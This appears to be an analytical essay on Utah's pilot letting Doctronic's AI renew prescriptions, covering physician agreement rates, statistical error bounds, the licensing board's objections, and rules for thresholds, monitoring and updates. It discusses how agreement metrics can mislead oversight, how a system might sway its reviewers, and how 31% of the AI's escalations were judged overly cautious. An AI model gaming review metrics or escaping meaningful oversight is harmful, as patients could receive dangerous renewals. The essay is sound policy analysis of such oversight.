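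The trial was too small to show whether the feedback reduced deaths. If about 15% of patients died in each group, the 95% confidence interval for the difference would extend roughly eight percentage points either way, and further once the analysis allowed for each physician treating several patients. The feedback could have prevented a third of the deaths without producing a statistically significant result. A trial would need about 4,700 patients in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in mortality from 15% to 13%.

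## Using agreement rates to let a system act without review

Regulators often have to decide whether a system may act alone before anyone has run a trial large enough to measure deaths or hospital admissions. In its prescription-renewal pilot, Utah plans to give Doctronic's AI more freedom as physicians review more of its decisions. Whether that is safe depends on how many decisions the physicians review, what information they can see, and how often they agree with the AI.

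### The three phases

The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's October 2025 agreement with the company divides the pilot into three phases. For the first 250 patients, a physician reviews each renewal before it goes to a pharmacy. For the next 1,000, the AI sends renewals directly to the pharmacy, and physicians review every decision afterwards. From then on, they review 5–10% of renewals each month.

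The agreement names physician concordance as a benchmark for the first phase but sets no rate that the AI must reach. The company must report concordance every month, separately for approvals and denials. *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026), an April letter from the Utah Department of Commerce, states that the AI must demonstrate "consistent safety" before the second phase, but it also gives no number.

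The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions* describes a stricter practice. A clinical AI ordinarily has to meet a numeric agreement rate before moving to lighter monitoring, and missing a benchmark "stops the advance". In Utah's pilot with Legion Health, whose AI renews psychiatric prescriptions, the office says the AI needs more than 98% agreement on its first 250 requests and more than 99% on the next 1,000.

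Later accounts of Doctronic's phases differ from the agreement. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy says the pilot was originally supposed to advance after 250 prescriptions, but the agreement counts patients. Under the revised rule, each group of medications advances separately after 250 prescriptions in that group, and only with the office's approval. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that the company will check 10% of cases in the second phase, but the agreement requires physicians to review them all.

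The pilot was still in its first phase in July 2026, when *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (Perrone, 2026) reported that the company expected to move to fully automated renewals soon. The original 12-month term ended in October 2026, and continuing the pilot requires a decision by the office.

### The first five months

In May 2026 Utah published results from the first five months of its AI prescribing pilot. TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* reports that the AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the reviewing physicians agreed with 91% of these recommendations. In the other 9% they wanted more information, such as a laboratory result. The AI escalated the remaining 28% of cases to a physician. The physicians considered 69% of these escalations appropriate and 31% overly cautious.

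The state's figures do not include an overall agreement rate, but one can be calculated by treating escalation as a decision. This assumes that a physician who wanted more information would not yet have renewed, and that one who called an escalation overly cautious would have.

| Per 100 requests | Physician would renew | Physician would not yet renew |
|---|---|---|
| AI recommends renewal | 65.5 | 6.5 |
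| AI escalates | 8.7 | 19.3 |

The AI and the physicians agree on about 85% of requests (65.5 + 19.3). Chance alone would produce about 61% agreement, so kappa is about 0.61. The right-hand column matters most for safety. The physicians would have held back 25.8 requests in every 100, and the AI recommended renewing 6.5 of those, or one in four, which can't be seen from either the overall agreement rate or the 91%.

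Not all of those renewals would have been dangerous, since a physician may want a laboratory result that turns out to be normal. About three months into the pilot, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's status page, *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, stated that Doctronic had rated its disagreements with physicians from "no risk" to "minor-to-moderate risk". But those ratings cover only disagreements, so they could not include a dangerous renewal that the physician also approved.

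The reviewers saw the AI's recommendation before giving their verdicts, which probably raised the agreement rate, though nobody has measured by how much. To find out, the state could have physicians decide a random sample of requests without seeing the recommendation, then compare how often their decisions match the AI's with the agreement rate in ordinary review.

### Counting approval by either of two physicians

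When the first physician did not approve a renewal, a second one reviewed the case. Fierce Healthcare reports that at least one of the two approved in 97% of cases, so the second physician must have approved about two-thirds of the renewals that the first had not.

Counting a renewal as approved if at least one physician approves it can only raise the approval rate, as could the re-examination of disagreements in the earlier Doctronic study. If two physicians each approve 91% of renewals independently, at least one will approve 1 − 0.09², or 99%. If each approves only 80%, the figure is still 96%. A high approval rate may therefore reflect the number of physicians asked more than the quality of the renewals.

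The reported 97% is lower than the 99% that would be expected if the first physicians' doubts were purely random. The second physicians approved about two-thirds of the disputed renewals, while the first physicians approved 91% of all renewals, so the disputed ones were probably harder to justify.

A stricter rule would require both physicians to approve. The share approved by both could be at most 91%, and it could be lower because the second physicians did not review the renewals that the first had approved. If they had objected to one in 20 of those, the share would have been about 86%.

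The State of Utah's *Healthcare AI* slides for the Medical Licensing Board report that reviewers agree with the AI as often as they agree with each other. This is the right comparison, but the slides omit both rates and do not identify which cases two physicians reviewed. If second physicians read mainly disputed renewals, the agreement between physicians would look artificially low. In the five-month results, the two physicians agreed on only about a third of disputed renewals.

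### What the reviews can detect

Even a perfect record over 250 patients leaves room for a fairly high rate of harm. The reasoning behind the earlier figure of 30,000 requests also gives the highest error rate compatible, at 95% confidence, with n independent decisions and no harmful error:

1 − 0.05^(1/n)

| Decisions reviewed, with no harmful error | Upper bound on the error rate | Harmful errors in 10,000 renewals at that rate |
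|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3.0% | 295 |
| 250 | 1.2% | 119 |
| 1,250 | 0.24% | 24 |

If physicians found no harmful renewals in the first phase, they still could not rule out a rate of one in 84. If they reviewed all 1,250 decisions across both phases and again found none, the upper bound on that rate would fall to about one in 418. If they checked only a tenth of the second phase, they would have reviewed 350 decisions in all, and a clean result would give an upper bound of about one in 117.

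These bounds assume that reviewers recognise every harmful error. If they recognised only half, the bound after 250 clean reviews would double to 2.4%. Reviewers could realistically miss errors because the physicians judge each renewal from information the AI gathered from a national record of dispensed drugs and the patient's answers to its questions. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy says in its policy memorandum that such a record may lack information such as recent kidney tests, blood pressure readings, new diagnoses and hospital notes showing that a doctor had stopped the drug. If the patient doesn't mention these things, the AI and the reviewer may both approve a dangerous renewal.

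The memorandum recommends encouraging patients to share their health records or book a free telehealth appointment, but letting them decline both. A requirement would exclude many patients with no regular doctor, an estimated 22% of adults in Utah. The office also argues that the drug list already leaves out the drugs for which records matter most. But the list includes metformin, and the memorandum itself names kidney tests as relevant to it.

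The state could estimate how much the reviewers miss by obtaining full records for a random sample of patients whose renewals the reviewers had approved, then having other physicians decide the same requests using those records. It could also test the reviewers' attention by adding a few requests with known dangers to their queue.

The mix of drugs matters too. The original list of about 190 drugs ranges from vitamin D to apixaban, a blood thinner that can cause serious bleeding. If only 20 of the first 250 patients took blood thinners, finding no errors among them would rule out only error rates above 14%. The new rule of 250 prescriptions per medication group is an improvement, as long as each group contains drugs with similar risks.

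Counting prescriptions instead of patients weakens the rule somewhat. Matt Pavelle, a co-founder of Doctronic, told Fierce Healthcare that many patients return almost immediately to renew a second or third drug. If the AI misses a patient's failing kidneys, it may make the same mistake with each of her prescriptions. With 250 prescriptions from 125 patients, the bound could be as high as 2.4%.

The pilot's safety record so far cannot fill these gaps. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy had received no reports of serious safety incidents after about three months, but physicians had checked every renewal before it reached a pharmacy, so the record reflects the AI and the physicians working together. It also depends on someone noticing an injury and connecting it with the renewal.

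### The dispute over the pilot

On 20 April 2026 the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) called for the pilot's immediate suspension in a letter signed by 11 of its 14 members. The signatories had learned of the pilot only after it started, and they argued that every refill requires a fresh assessment of the dose, side effects, drug interactions and whether the drug still works. The Board's chair, Alan Smith, speaking for himself, told Perrone that he often finds a patient's medical history or situation has changed after six months. A blood thinner that was suitable in January may be dangerous by July if the patient has developed a stomach ulcer.

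The American College of Physicians (2026) also expressed concern in June, and urged the Board to press for strong safeguards and physician oversight.

State officials refused to suspend the pilot because physicians were still reviewing every renewal before it was issued. That is a good answer to fears about the first phase, but it does not address the more important question of whether 250 reviews are enough to end prior review. The officials did invite the Board to examine agreement and escalation rates with them, and the state later set up a joint working group.

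The office argues more broadly that the AI should be compared with ordinary practice, in which physicians may approve refills after a brief look and patients may wait weeks for an appointment. Its memorandum cites an estimate that failure to take medication as prescribed is associated with about 125,000 deaths a year in the United States. Waiting can harm patients, and a standard that ignored this harm would favour a program that refused everyone. But the comparison requires data on both the AI and ordinary practice. The pilot's results do not show how often ordinary renewals harm patients, and at three months the office had no robust evidence of the AI's benefits.

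Eric Bressman, a physician at the University of Pennsylvania, told Perrone that Utah should have demanded data on refills before the launch. Doctronic's proposal had relied on its study of urgent-care diagnoses, which did not test whether the AI could renew prescriptions safely. The company planned to publish peer-reviewed studies later in 2026.

The company considers its initial drug list very conservative and hopes to expand it once the system has proved safe. The company's other founder, Adam Oskowitz, told Fierce Healthcare that it could "tune the system" to approve more renewals, because physicians had found many escalations too cautious. The state office thinks it is appropriate for a new system to be too cautious and is in no rush to change that.

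The physicians who made that judgement work for Doctronic, as do the others who reviewed the pilot's decisions. Despite this conflict of interest, they objected to 9% of the renewals. The state has started an independent review and plans third-party validation of the reported data. The independent reviewers will need to read original requests, including some where the AI and the company's physicians agreed.

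### Setting a threshold

A threshold for ending prior review should be based on errors that could hurt someone. For example, the state could require 95% confidence that fewer than one in 200 of the AI's renewals would put a patient at risk of serious harm. About 600 reviewed renewals with no such error would meet that standard. If reviewers found one error, the test would need about 950 renewals, and if they found two, about 1,260. The state should fix the sample size and the number of permitted errors in advance, because a company that could keep testing until the results happened to look good would have several chances to pass an unsafe system.

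Agreement rates can supply further conditions. One should limit the share of requests that physicians would hold back but the AI would renew, which was about 25% in the first five months. Another should limit needless escalations, because a program could avoid every dangerous renewal by escalating every request. A single overall rate combines the two errors, so a drop in needless escalations, the less serious error, could hide a rise in renewals that physicians would hold back.

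Legion's pass marks are clearer than Doctronic's unspecified benchmark, but they count all disagreements equally. Requiring more than 98% agreement on 250 requests permits up to four disagreements, whether they concern a missing form or a potentially fatal drug interaction. A system with a long-run agreement rate of only 97% would also pass by chance about 13% of the time.

A high pass mark can reward a system for influencing its reviewers. If two physicians deciding separately agree on 90% of requests, a system is unlikely to reach 98% unless its recommendations influence the reviewers. Legion's narrower drug list and strict escalation rules may make its cases easier to agree on. To know whether 98% is reasonable, the state would have to measure how often physicians agree on the same requests when they decide independently.

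The threshold must therefore come with rules for how reviewers work. They should have no stake in the company, see the fullest available medical record, and write down their own decision before seeing the AI's. If one physician objects to a renewal, it should count as a disagreement even if a second physician would approve it. New evidence, such as the missing kidney test, can show whether the objection was justified, and the state can report the corrected result separately. The state should also check a random sample of agreements against equally complete evidence.

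The state should make clear which patients and drugs a pass covers. Success with blood-pressure tablets is little evidence of success with blood thinners, and patients who shared their records may not represent those who refused. The state also needs a rule for withdrawing permission. The agreement lets the office end the pilot at any time but sets no error rate at which physicians must again review renewals before they are issued. One possible rule would return the whole medication group to the first phase after a single seriously harmful renewal, until investigators had found and corrected the cause.

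### Monitoring and retesting

Monthly samples track common disagreements well but often miss rare harm. Suppose the AI issues 1,000 prescription renewals a month and one in 1,000 is seriously harmful. Reviewing a random 5% would cover 600 renewals in a year, with a 55% chance of finding no harmful errors. Reviewing 10% would reduce that chance to 30%, but the review would still happen after patients had received their drugs.

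Physicians could make better use of the same time by reviewing every blood-thinner renewal and fewer vitamin prescriptions. The overall agreement rate would then have to be weighted to reflect the normal mix of prescriptions. Doctronic also promises to have a model judge examine every patient interaction. The judge's warnings could help physicians find suspicious cases, but physicians should still review a random sample because the judge may miss the same dangers as the AI.

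Monitoring should include what happens to patients. The agreement requires Doctronic to report harm from a renewal when the company becomes aware of it. A patient who goes to another hospital with internal bleeding may never tell Doctronic, so someone should contact patients after a renewal and, with their permission, check hospital records. For blood thinners, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy proposed questions about bleeding before every refill, a physician's visit after about 90 days and reviews twice a year, which could prevent harm as well as reveal it.

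Updates can make earlier results obsolete. Michelle Mello, a Stanford health-policy professor quoted by TechTarget, warns that a company may make significant changes to an accepted system without the scrutiny the system first received. Doctronic's agreement allows regular updates to the AI's clinical guidelines and safety settings, but does not require a return to the first phase after a major change.

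Suppose an update makes the AI renew every request that physicians thought it had escalated needlessly, along with a quarter of those it had rightly escalated.

| Per 100 requests | First five months | After the imagined update |
|---|---|---|
| Both would renew | 65.5 | 74.2 |
| AI would renew, physician would not yet | 6.5 | 11.3 |
| Both would hold back | 19.3 | 14.5 |
| AI escalates, physician would renew | 8.7 | 0 |
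| Overall agreement | 85% | 89% |
| Kappa | 0.61 | 0.66 |

Overall agreement and kappa both improve, but the AI now renews 74% more requests that a physician would have held back. Agreement on the AI's renewals alone falls from 91% to 87%, so the monthly reports need to show agreement on renewals separately.

Before releasing an update, the company should run the old and new versions on the same stored requests, including all those that physicians had held back. Independent physicians should examine every request that the old version escalates but the new one renews. An update that corrects a spelling mistake may need nothing more. If an update could affect which requests the AI renews, the state should require a new period in which physicians review renewals before they are issued, for each affected medication group, with the same sample size and error limits as before. Testing on stored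 requests is not enough for such an update, because the new version may ask patients different questions and miss a danger that the old one would have uncovered.
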